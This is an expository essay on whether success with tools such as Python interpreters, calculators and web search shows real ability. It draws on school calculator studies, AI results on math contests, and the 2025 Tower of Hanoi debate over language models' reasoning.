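Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over whether language models did badly on a test because they lacked a Python interpreter. The task was to complete letter patterns. If ABC becomes ABE, the last letter has moved forward two places, so MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models a shuffled alphabet and asked for the same kind of analogy. The models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, which models could not do reliably without a tool such as Python. Millière and Rathkopf note that people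 have to keep track of positions too, but this may hinder them less because they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

This defence works only if counting is separate from the ability under test. In a test of reasoning by analogy, an interpreter that counts letters removes an obstacle, much as the puppet shows did for the babies. But if the test is meant to measure counting, the interpreter does the task for the model, which is then closer to the student who cheats. An interpreter running a ready-made program for letter analogies would likewise hide a missing ability to reason by analogy. Testers therefore have to decide what they are measuring before they decide whether to allow an interpreter.

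### Would the tool have worked for anyone?

The sceptic's case against tool-assisted success can be set out in four steps:

1. Given the same input, a tool returns the same correct result whoever or whatever supplied that input.
2. So, with the tool, callers that understand a problem and callers that don't will answer it correctly equally often.
3. A correct answer is evidence of understanding only if callers that understand are more likely to give it.
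4. Therefore, a correct answer obtained with a tool is no evidence of understanding.

Step 3 is a standard rule about evidence. If *R* is a right answer and *U* is understanding, the strength of *R* as evidence for *U* is the ratio *P*(*R* | *U*) / *P*(*R* | not *U*). Step 2 makes this ratio 1, so a right answer should not change anyone's mind.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. A calculator gives everyone the right result for the expression they enter, but the expression may be wrong for the problem. Suppose a straight fence is 1,368 metres long, with a post every 9 metres and one at each end. The calculator returns 152 to anyone who enters 1368 ÷ 9, but the fence needs 153 posts. If 90% of callers who understand the problem get it right, and only 30% of the others do, a right answer is three times as likely from a caller who understands. Someone who started out 50% confident that a caller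 understood should then be 75% confident after one right answer. The Qwen model that wrote its false assumptions into a Python program is another example of a caller failing with a tool that worked perfectly.

Step 2 holds when the question already contains the tool's input. For example, multiplying eight-digit numbers with a calculator requires little more than copying, so the sceptic is nearly right in that case.

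For other questions, defenders can say that choosing the tool, framing the problem and checking the result require understanding. A sceptic can answer that a model may do all of this by following familiar patterns. Problems about fence posts are common in textbooks, and a model may have learned that such wording calls for dividing and then adding one. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, calls this kind of shortcut "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. The model builds an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data without having the general ability.

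For Searle, no test of behaviour could show that a machine understands, because the man in the room could pass it by following rules. His objection would apply equally to a model that did every sum unaided, so tools make no difference to it. Other sceptics think behaviour can be evidence of understanding if testers rule out other explanations. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success (2026)* mentions a common view among philosophers that understanding involves grasping explanatory connections as well as having true beliefs. If that view is right, a model that understands the fence problem should respond to changes that affect why the answer is right.

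| Change to the test | Expected if the model follows familiar wording | Expected if it understands the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The fence becomes a closed loop of the same length | It still adds a post and answers 153 | It answers 152 |
| The calculator returns 15 for 1368 ÷ 9 | It answers 16 | It notices that the result is far too small |
| A tool with a promising name does something irrelevant | It calls the tool and uses the result | It ignores the tool or discards the result |
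| The tester asks why the method works | Its reason doesn't fit the calculation it made | Its reason fits, and also predicts its answer for the loop |

Mitchell models such controls on the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been responding to facial expressions that the questioners made unknowingly.

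*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), from Mitchell's group, reports an experiment along the lines of the last row. It used simple puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. Three models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had to produce the new grid and state the rule, both with and without Python tools. According to Mitchell, when the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, their rule was wrong or fitted the examples without capturing the intended concept. Because she gives a single figure for the models, we can't tell whether Python widened the gap, and a model's stated rule may differ from the process it actually used. Still, a score based only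 on the grids would have overstated how often the models had found the intended idea.

Looking inside a model could provide stronger evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that researchers trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Although nobody had shown the model a board, the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this internal representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In an equivalent experiment on tool use, researchers might look for an internal representation of whether the fence is closed, change it, and see whether the model writes a different calculation.

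### Shanahan on models and the systems around them

All of these tests have to be applied to something, and Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that people often choose the wrong thing. What he calls the "bare-bones" model, with no harness or tools, only estimates which words are likely to come next. If asked which country is south of Rwanda, it may produce "Burundi", but knowing that this word is likely to follow is different from knowing where Burundi is. He points out that someone can know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about the world. He accepts that the model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

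It makes sense to ask whether the larger system has beliefs. Shanahan answers no for a simple chatbot, because it cannot check what it says against the world. He then considers a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its model to keep its predictions accurate. The case for attributing beliefs is more compelling here, but only for the system as a whole. The model inside is still a sequence predictor and has no more access to the world than before.

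Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he meant chatbots are just word predictors and could never believe anything, as some readers had thought. He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", which he thinks belongs originally to situations in which someone finds something out and acts or speaks differently as a result. A person can go and see whether a pot is full of water, while a simple chatbot can't. In his view, systems that take in images are closer to such situations than plain chatbots, systems that can retrieve web pages or run Python are closer still, and robots are closest.

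Shanahan differs from Searle, who thought that cameras and motors would only give the man in the room more symbols to handle. For Shanahan, a system that ran a program, saw it fail and corrected its answer would have done a little of what people do when they change their beliefs. That is a reason to use the word "belief" with fewer caveats when describing the system that ran the program. It does not mean that the model could have reached the answer alone.

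### Arguments from 2026

Some defenders of machine intelligence rely mainly on the breadth of what models can do. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that we should judge machines by increasingly demanding evidence, as we do people. Erika Johnson's article for the University of California describes their three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged the leading models to have reached the second tier. Breadth is good evidence that a model isn't just a lookup table, but it doesn't show whether a result came from the model alone or from the system that includes its tools, so the argument also needs a record of the tools each result depended on.

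Van Duijn and colleagues address tools more directly. They start from a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but fails when the other asks for help against a bear, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. A model with tools is not quite like the octopus, because if it deletes a file and then can't open it, it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete" and "file".

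Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument, but they don't claim it establishes understanding. The feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers train it further on records of the work. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting through tools changes how a model represents word meanings.

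## Calculators in mathematics examinations

Schools had to decide whether success with a calculator counts long before anyone asked a similar question about language models using tools. As with Python in the letter puzzles, whether a calculator is acceptable depends on the ability the test is meant to measure, which test designers call the "construct".

Suppose a pupil has to work out 38 × 47 in an examination. If the question is meant to test multiplication, getting 1,786 with a calculator shows little more than that the pupil can press the right keys. In another question, a phone company charges $23.75 a month plus 18 cents a message, and the pupil has to work out how many messages a customer sent for a bill of $41.39. This question is probably meant to test whether the pupil can turn a situation into a calculation, in this case by subtracting the monthly charge and dividing the remaining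 $17.64 by 0.18 to get 98. A calculator is useful here because a pupil who sets up the calculation correctly could otherwise fail through a slip in the long division, which the designers aren't trying to test.

The wording of the phone question does not determine what it is meant to measure. A teacher might set it to find out whether pupils can divide by a decimal, but the answers would not show this if pupils used calculators.

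### Nine-year-olds with and without calculators

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national survey of what American pupils can do, gave a random sample of nine-year-olds access to calculators for ten arithmetic questions that other children answered with pencil and paper. Loveless (2004) compared the results from 1999 in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, a draft paper for an education conference.

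| Operation | Right with pencil and paper | Right with a calculator available |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| Subtraction | 59.7% | 89.2% |
| Multiplication | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Division | 48.3% | 77.1% |
| All ten questions | 57.2% | 85.3% |

If 80% counts as mastery, the children had mastered multiplication with calculators but were far from mastering it without them. During the 1990s, the overall score rose by 2.4 percentage points with calculators and fell by 1.9 points without them. The gap between black and white pupils narrowed by 4.1 points with calculators and widened by 3.1 points without them.

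Loveless concludes that calculators make such questions misleading if "computing" means computing without technological help. By that definition, saying that a child who needs a calculator can compute is like saying that a child who needs training wheels can ride a bicycle. Someone who only needs people with calculators to get correct totals could reasonably prefer the higher figure.

Children who had a calculator available still missed almost 23% of the division questions. Some may have entered the numbers in the wrong order, and others may not have used the calculator at all, since the survey recorded only that they had one. Among thirteen-year-olds, Loveless found no significant difference between results with and without a calculator on percentage questions, possibly because the hard part is knowing which number to divide by which, and a calculator doesn't help with that. But there were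 only a few such questions, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

Many tests allow calculators on the grounds that the tests measure problem solving, not arithmetic. Loveless accepts this reasoning but objects that almost any problem worth solving requires some arithmetic, so pupils who are bad at it can solve only trivial problems. Defenders of calculators could reply that these pupils will have calculators outside school too. But a pupil who can't estimate a product will have trouble noticing a mistyped digit. Minnesota addressed this in 2004 by adding seven computation questions to its basic skills test and barring calculators on those questions only.

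### Taught with a calculator, tested without one

Researchers have also studied whether regular calculator use weakens pupils' skills without one. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that calculators improved basic skills in every grade except the fourth, when pupils are nine or ten. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) used methods based on Hembree's to combine 53 studies, and Ellington published a similar analysis of 54 studies in 2003. According to Loveless, these reviews generally found that calculators do not harm paper-and-pencil skills and that they improve pupils' attitudes to mathematics.

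The measured benefit of using calculators in lessons depends heavily on whether the final test allows them. Loveless describes studies that compared pupils who had used calculators in lessons with pupils who had not. In thirteen studies that allowed calculators on the computation test, the calculator group scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in that group did better than about two-thirds of the comparison group. In fifteen studies that barred calculators from the test, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance.

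Both ways of testing can be unfair. A test without calculators ignores a skill that one group has practised for months, and a test with them makes skill with the calculator look like skill at arithmetic. The thirteen studies and the fifteen may also have differed in other ways, so the test condition may not explain the whole gap between 0.43 and 0.03.

These pupils fared better than Cheng and colleagues' small Qwen model, which got worse at working without tools after training only on tool use. But there is little evidence about young children. Fewer than a fifth of the studies in Ellington's 2003 analysis included pupils in the fourth grade or below, the years in which schools teach basic arithmetic. Ellington therefore advised using calculators at that age only for experimentation and developing concepts.

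### Which calculator, and for which examination?

The SAT is an American university admissions test. In *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, Dorans and Lawrence (1994) examined how allowing calculators affected individual SAT questions. Some questions became unsuitable because they measured different skills. For example, a question asking for 38 × 47 would test whether students could use a calculator rather than whether they could multiply by hand.

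Dorans and Lawrence also identified a problem with comparing scores. Testing organisations use different sets of questions on different dates, and often include some shared questions, called an anchor, to put the results on one scale. If two groups do equally well on the anchor, the organisation treats them as equally able. If only one group has calculators, the anchor may be easier for that group, and the organisation would mistake the calculators' help for ability. Dorans and Lawrence concluded that both groups must take the anchor under the same condition.

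Exam designers can also write questions on which calculators make little difference. *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* (Morgan and Stevens, 1991) reports a trial of calculus examinations with nearly 7,000 students from more than 400 high schools. One section had 40 questions that students could solve without a calculator, but about half of the students were allowed to use one. Calculators made a substantial difference on only three questions. Scores were also more internally consistent among students without calculators, meaning that students who did well on some questions were more likely to do well on the others.

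Students who reported having more advanced calculators, such as those that draw graphs, did better in both sections of the trial. This is weak evidence that the calculators helped, because stronger students may have been more likely to own them.

Under College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy*, students may now use a calculator throughout the mathematics section, and the testing software has one built in. College Board bans calculators with a computer algebra system, which can rearrange and solve equations symbolically. Students must also delete any programs that do algebra from the calculators they bring. College Board has these rules because it thinks computer algebra can interfere with measuring the abilities the SAT is designed to test. It allows the same systems on its Advanced Placement examinations, where it says they don't cause this problem.

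The equation 3(*x* − 4) = 2*x* + 7 shows the effect of the ban. An ordinary calculator helps with the arithmetic but leaves the algebra to the student, whereas a computer algebra system returns *x* = 19 once the student types in the equation. However, a student with a permitted graphing calculator can still avoid rearranging the equation by plotting both sides as lines and reading off where they cross. This takes some mathematics, but probably not the mathematics the examiners meant to test.

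### Overrating what one knows after a web search

Testers need a separate result without tools partly because people are poor judges of what they could do alone. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher and two colleagues gave people questions such as how a zip works. Half looked up the explanations on the web, and the other half received the same explanations directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even when their searches turned up nothing useful.

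These ratings were not checked against actual explanations, so the higher ones may have been accurate. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) came closer to testing this in eight experiments with 1,917 people. Participants answered ten general-knowledge questions, either from memory or with Google. According to *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (Reynolds, 2021), Google users got more answers right but also became more confident in their own memories. They predicted higher scores for themselves on a second test without Google than the other group predicted, but they did no better.

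Ward's participants were wrong about how well they would do without a search engine, wherever one puts the boundary of the mind. This matters for the argument about Otto because a supporter of the extended mind could otherwise defend the participants' confidence by saying that people who always have a search engine to hand really do know what it can find.

Ward also found ways to remove the effect. Sanchez (2022) reports in *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* that participants who had to write down an answer before consulting Google, in effect taking a test without tools first, were less confident in their abilities and predicted lower scores on a later test than those who simply searched. Delaying the search results by 25 seconds also removed the effect. In *We’re Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*, an article from Ward's business school, Texas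 McCombs, Ward suggests that Google normally answers so fast that people have no chance to find out what they know.

Reynolds reports that after easy questions, searching did not change how people judged themselves, and that after hard ones it changed only their predictions about future tests. Ward's explanation is that people can usually tell whether they know the answer to a very easy or very hard question, and are least certain about those in between.

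Attempts to repeat this work have given mixed results. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the effect again across four experiments. In the last one, people who did not search but saw search results with short previews before reading the explanations were as confident as people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think the previews made the explanations feel familiar, so the inflated confidence may owe less to searching itself than Fisher supposed. Bittner and Storm (2021), in *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments*, found no conclusive evidence that searching changes how people judge their own knowledge.

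A related finding has been harder to reproduce. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that hard questions make people think of computers, which then slows their responses to words about computers and search engines. Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce this in 2018, though Sparrow objected that the replication had shown participants each word four times. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* reports another attempt that found no clear effect. These studies tested what comes to mind after a hard question, so their results do not contradict Ward's finding about predicted and actual scores.

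### Python and a contest meant for pencil and paper

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a high-school contest that bans calculators. AI developers adopted it as a test for their models, and in 2025 some published results both with and without a Python interpreter. These scores are now of historical interest because the leading models get almost every problem right on contests of this kind, but the dispute over Python still shows how a tool can change what a test measures.

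When xAI released its model Grok 4, it reported higher scores on two mathematics contests, the AIME and the HMMT, with Python than without. xAI then paid the research organisation Epoch AI to assess the model's mathematics, while leaving it full editorial control. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objects to xAI's use of Python. The contest writers meant people to solve the problems by hand and did not design them to stay difficult for someone who can write code.

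Epoch AI's example is the last problem of the 2025 AIME. The task is to count the ordered triples of positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, none larger than 729, for which *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ is a multiple of 2,187. A programmer can solve it with three nested loops that try all 387,420,489 combinations and count the 885,735 that work.

A contestant working by hand needs some number theory. Every cube leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. Since 2,187 is a multiple of 9, the three remainders must add up to a multiple of 9. So either all three numbers are multiples of 3, or exactly one is, and the cubes of the other two leave remainders of 1 and 8. Similar work gives 531,441 triples in the first case and 354,294 in the second. Whoever writes the program can skip this reasoning and only has to restate the question in code.

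Epoch AI gave Grok 4 this problem 100 times, and it answered correctly twice. The system's score with Python would therefore include credit for a problem that the model could rarely solve by reasoning in text. By the standard Dorans and Lawrence applied to the SAT, the problem becomes unsuitable once the solver has an interpreter.

The objection is only to this use of Python. Bartosz Naskręcki, one of two mathematicians whom Epoch AI hired to try the model, was impressed that it explored ideas by writing small scripts. In research, the aim is to find the answer, so nobody needs to keep the problem difficult.

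For its own assessment, Epoch AI combined independent results on the AIME, the HMMT and a practice version of the AIME. Grok 4 scored 88% overall, against 85% for the previous best models. Only four of the 105 problems had not been solved by any model, and Epoch AI already called this class of problem "very nearly saturated".

Even without Python, the contest may not measure the same thing in a model as in a teenager. Another 2025 problem rotates the parabola *y* = *x*² − 4 by 60 degrees about the origin and asks where the new curve meets the old one in the lower right quarter of the plane. A clever contestant notices that the rotation is equivalent here to a reflection in the line *y* = −√3*x*. The crossing point must lie on that line, which leaves only a quadratic equation to solve. The models that Epoch AI examined instead wrote out the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation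 into the other and solved the resulting fourth-degree equation.

Epoch AI calls this method "grinding". Contestants have little time and make mistakes, so the contest rewards those who find a short solution. A model that can do long algebra reliably has less need to find one. Its score without tools is good evidence that it can carry out long calculations in text, but weaker evidence of the insight that the same score would suggest in a person.

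### What an Olympiad score depends on

Other conditions can matter as much as a calculator. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a harder contest for school pupils, requires full proofs, which makes a short program much less useful. When the independent evaluators at MathArena tested models on the 2025 Olympiad, they had each model write 32 answers to each problem and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament. Human graders then marked the winning answer. In MathArena's earlier work on proofs, this method had almost doubled the models' performance. Pupils sitting the Olympiad have no comparable chance to write 32 complete solutions and submit the best.

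The prompt also affected the score. Many of Grok 4's first answers gave a final result with almost no reasoning, which earns few points in a contest that grades proofs. Its developers suggested a short prompt they had used in training, and when MathArena reran the test with it, the score rose from 12% to 21%. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the bare answers were poor evidence about the model's ability to write proofs, because it had hardly been trying to write any. Even in the second run, no single attempt at a problem earned more than three of the seven points.

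Google and OpenAI announced scores equivalent to about 83% on the same Olympiad, using unreleased experimental systems. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, then reported matching those scores with the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing only the prompts and the software around the model. Epoch AI did not check this result in depth but found it entirely plausible. If Yang is right, the model already had what it needed for a gold-medal score, but a test with only a simple prompt would not have shown this.

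## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of 2025

The month before that Olympiad, six researchers at Apple reported that leading AI models broke down on a well-known puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, once it had more than about seven disks. They had not allowed the models to run code. Critics soon replied that models of the same kind could write a correct program for a much larger puzzle, and could solve it when they had a Python interpreter. The two sides mostly agreed about what the models had done, but not about whether it showed a limit in their reasoning.

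### The puzzle and Apple's experiment

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the *N* − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the third peg, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves. Three disks take seven moves, and 20 disks take more than a million.

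Someone can fail at the Tower of Hanoi by not finding the method, a failure of planning, or by making a mistake while carrying it out, a failure of execution. The method is short and the same for any number of disks, so adding disks mainly adds steps to execute.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used Hanoi and three other puzzles because they could make each one larger without changing its rules. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap ends by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. Blocks World involves restacking blocks in a given order.

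The study focused on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. For comparison, Shojaee and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce long reasoning, and Claude with thinking off. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The models had to list every move. A simulator checked the list, and one wrong move failed the attempt.

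On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and in none with nine.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the recursive method for Hanoi into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. They expected this to help, since finding a method should take more work than following one. The models still failed at about the same size. Critics suggested that the models had already learned this famous method, so supplying it gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, and again found no real improvement. But the procedure they supplied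 for Checker Jumping is a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it still has to do a lot of exploring. The Hanoi result is better evidence that the models could fail to carry out a complete plan.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the other moves. Its chance of completing *m* moves without a mistake is *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. The table uses an accuracy of 99.9% per move and an estimated ten tokens per move.

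| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of a faultless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

If a model has a constant error rate per move, adding a disk roughly squares its chance of success, so its performance can appear to collapse suddenly. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) criticizes the Apple study for never comparing its results with such a baseline. A constant error rate would also explain why supplying the method didn't help, because a model that makes one mistake per thousand moves would do so whether it found the method itself or was given it.

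Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation. Models usually choose each token partly at random, which could introduce occasional errors into a long list. When the researchers turned the randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. So random choice was not the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it, and those mistakes add up in the same way.

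Several of Apple's other findings don't fit a constant error rate. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means 24 successes in 25 attempts, its accuracy was about 99.87% per move, which predicts a success rate of about 71% with eight disks. Its actual rate with eight disks was close to zero, and its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, so its errors must have become more frequent in the larger puzzle. Claude also failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, although the opening moves follow the same simple pattern in both puzzles.

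The River Crossing results are even harder to explain this way. With three pairs of people, the solution has 11 moves, which a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete 99% of the time. Claude typically made a mistake by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training. Each move also involves more choices than in Hanoi, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

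The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a basic limit on how such models use extra computation. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person who sees that a puzzle will take thousands of moves and stops trying. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

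### Asking for a program instead of a list

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of its objections concern the design of the experiment. At ten tokens per move, no model could have listed the solution to a puzzle with more than 12 disks within the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But Lawsen concedes that the token limit can't explain the failures with eight or nine disks. Khan and colleagues estimate eight tokens per move and put the ceiling at about 13 disks. They say this matches the points where models failed in Apple's tests, but those models failed with far fewer disks.

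Lawsen suggests instead that the models understood the pattern and chose to stop. Some outputs included a note that the list was being cut short to keep it from getting too long. This may explain some failures, but a model that only stops early should leave a short list of correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that their simulator typically found a wrong move early in the list.

Lawsen was right about River Crossing. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the study had counted every answer to these cases as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them too, and pointed out that the models had already been failing with three pairs, a solvable case.

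Lawsen then asked the models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the 32,767 Hanoi moves for 15 disks, rather than list the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this in under 5,000 tokens with "very high accuracy". Lawsen gives no percentages and says there were too few trials for strong statistics.

The models needed no tool in Lawsen's test, because the program was their answer and a computer was needed only to check it. The success was therefore their own, but writing a program is a different task from carrying out the moves. A recursive program for Hanoi takes only a few lines, almost regardless of the number of disks. It is also a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so the models had probably seen it many times. The test shows that they could state the plan, but not that they had worked it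 out for themselves or could follow it for thousands of moves. This is consistent with Apple's finding that supplying the plan didn't help.

### Interpreters and scratchpads

Khan and colleagues tested actual tool use, but they used the River Crossing puzzle and relied on single recorded conversations. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve the puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and sometimes declared solvable versions logically impossible. With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan in Python, found that it failed and switched to a method that worked. An older model, GPT-4o, solved the puzzles with up to five pairs using Python, but with 20 it used a faulty method and presented the invalid result as a solution.

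Since both models had an interpreter, access to Python alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. o4-mini itself noticed that its plan had failed and replaced it. But two conversations are too few to show how reliably either model does this.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, ran a more systematic comparison with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. Each model made five attempts at each puzzle size under each of four conditions. It either answered directly, wrote a program for Python to run, wrote a program and worked through it itself in text, or used a scratchpad. The scratchpad let it answer in up to five parts and carry notes on the disks' positions from one part to the next. The table shows how many of the five attempts succeeded on Hanoi.

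| Condition | DeepSeek-V3, 7 disks | DeepSeek-R1, 7 disks | Either model, 9, 11 or 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Scratchpad | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Program worked through by the model | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Program run by Python | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The last two rows isolate execution unusually well because the model wrote its method as code in both. With nine or more disks, it succeeded only when Python ran the code. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. They never succeeded at seven disks without Python, but with it they succeeded on every attempt at every size.

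Song and colleagues had suspected that the models in Apple's study reached their output limits before finishing their answers, but their own scratchpad results make this unlikely for Hanoi with nine disks. The 511-move solution takes about 5,000 tokens to write out, and DeepSeek-R1 could write 64,000 even without splitting its answer into parts.

On the other puzzles, Python helped some models much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 solved Blocks World in all five attempts at every size, whereas DeepSeek-V3 solved it in only one of five. Every model's score with Python was the same for three blocks as for 13. That makes sense if each attempt produced a general program, since a correct program works at any size and a faulty one may fail at every size. Python removed the difficulty caused by the length of the solution, but the models still had to find a method.

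No model solved Checker Jumping with three or more pieces of each colour, even with Python. A correct search program would solve the small versions quickly, so either the models' programs were wrong or there was a fault in how Song and colleagues collected and checked the answers. There is also reason to doubt their River Crossing results. They report that DeepSeek-R1 with Python succeeded in four out of five attempts with seven, nine, 11 and 13 pairs, and say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but Lawsen showed that those puzzles can't be solved with Apple's three-person boat.

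Shojaee and colleagues defend not allowing tools. They compare their tests to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly, because the teacher wants to know what the students understand. They also cite Searle's Chinese Room to argue that someone could use a tool effectively without understanding the problem. If the tests are meant to measure the ability to carry out a long procedure in text, using a code interpreter would indeed replace that ability.

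They go further and ask how a model that can't follow a long series of steps could write complex code or coordinate several tools. The Hanoi results show that a model can have one ability without the other, since models that never managed nine disks by themselves wrote a correct program every time. Hanoi is an easy case, however, because the program is so familiar. Song and colleagues' results on Checker Jumping leave open how well these models would have done with a program they had to invent.

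### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a system of language models can solve a large Hanoi puzzle without any model running code. The system, called MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks and got all 1,048,575 moves right. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning.

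MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves. For each move, the harness gives the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the harness passes both to a new call. The harness requests each move at least three times and accepts an answer only when it is three votes ahead of any other. It also discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that replies with muddled reasoning often had these faults.

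If the model is right with probability *p* on each call, and its mistakes are independent and always produce the same wrong answer, the chance of getting all *s* moves right with a lead of *k* votes is

[1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>]<sup>−*s*</sup>

With 99.9% accuracy and no voting (*k* = 1), the chance of completing 20 disks is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The model's mistakes were not entirely independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting, but such difficult moves were rare enough for the method to work.

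Meyerson and colleagues also found that, when the model had the current position, its error rate on single moves stayed much the same as they added disks. This helps to explain the rising error rate in Apple's results. The difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the position through a long answer as the model's own earlier output grows.

MAKER is not a counterexample to Apple's claim about what a model can do in one long attempt, because each call made at most one move. It also didn't test planning, since Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy so that they could study execution separately. The model chose every move, but the harness divided up the work, carried the position forward and counted the votes.

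### Newer models, and a doubtful test of reasoning

Later work has continued to test how well models carry out long solutions. In one prompt from *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the model must list the first 30 moves for ten disks with shuffled labels. The prompt includes a rule for using the move number to find which disk to move. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary, and the first 1 from the right is in the third place, so the third-smallest disk moves. Because the prompt supplies the method, a wrong move would be a failure of execution, not planning.

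Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and four other models on nine puzzles, including Hanoi. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the puzzle. They had proposed that performance should decline gradually if a model is really reasoning, and collapse abruptly if it relies on rules of thumb.

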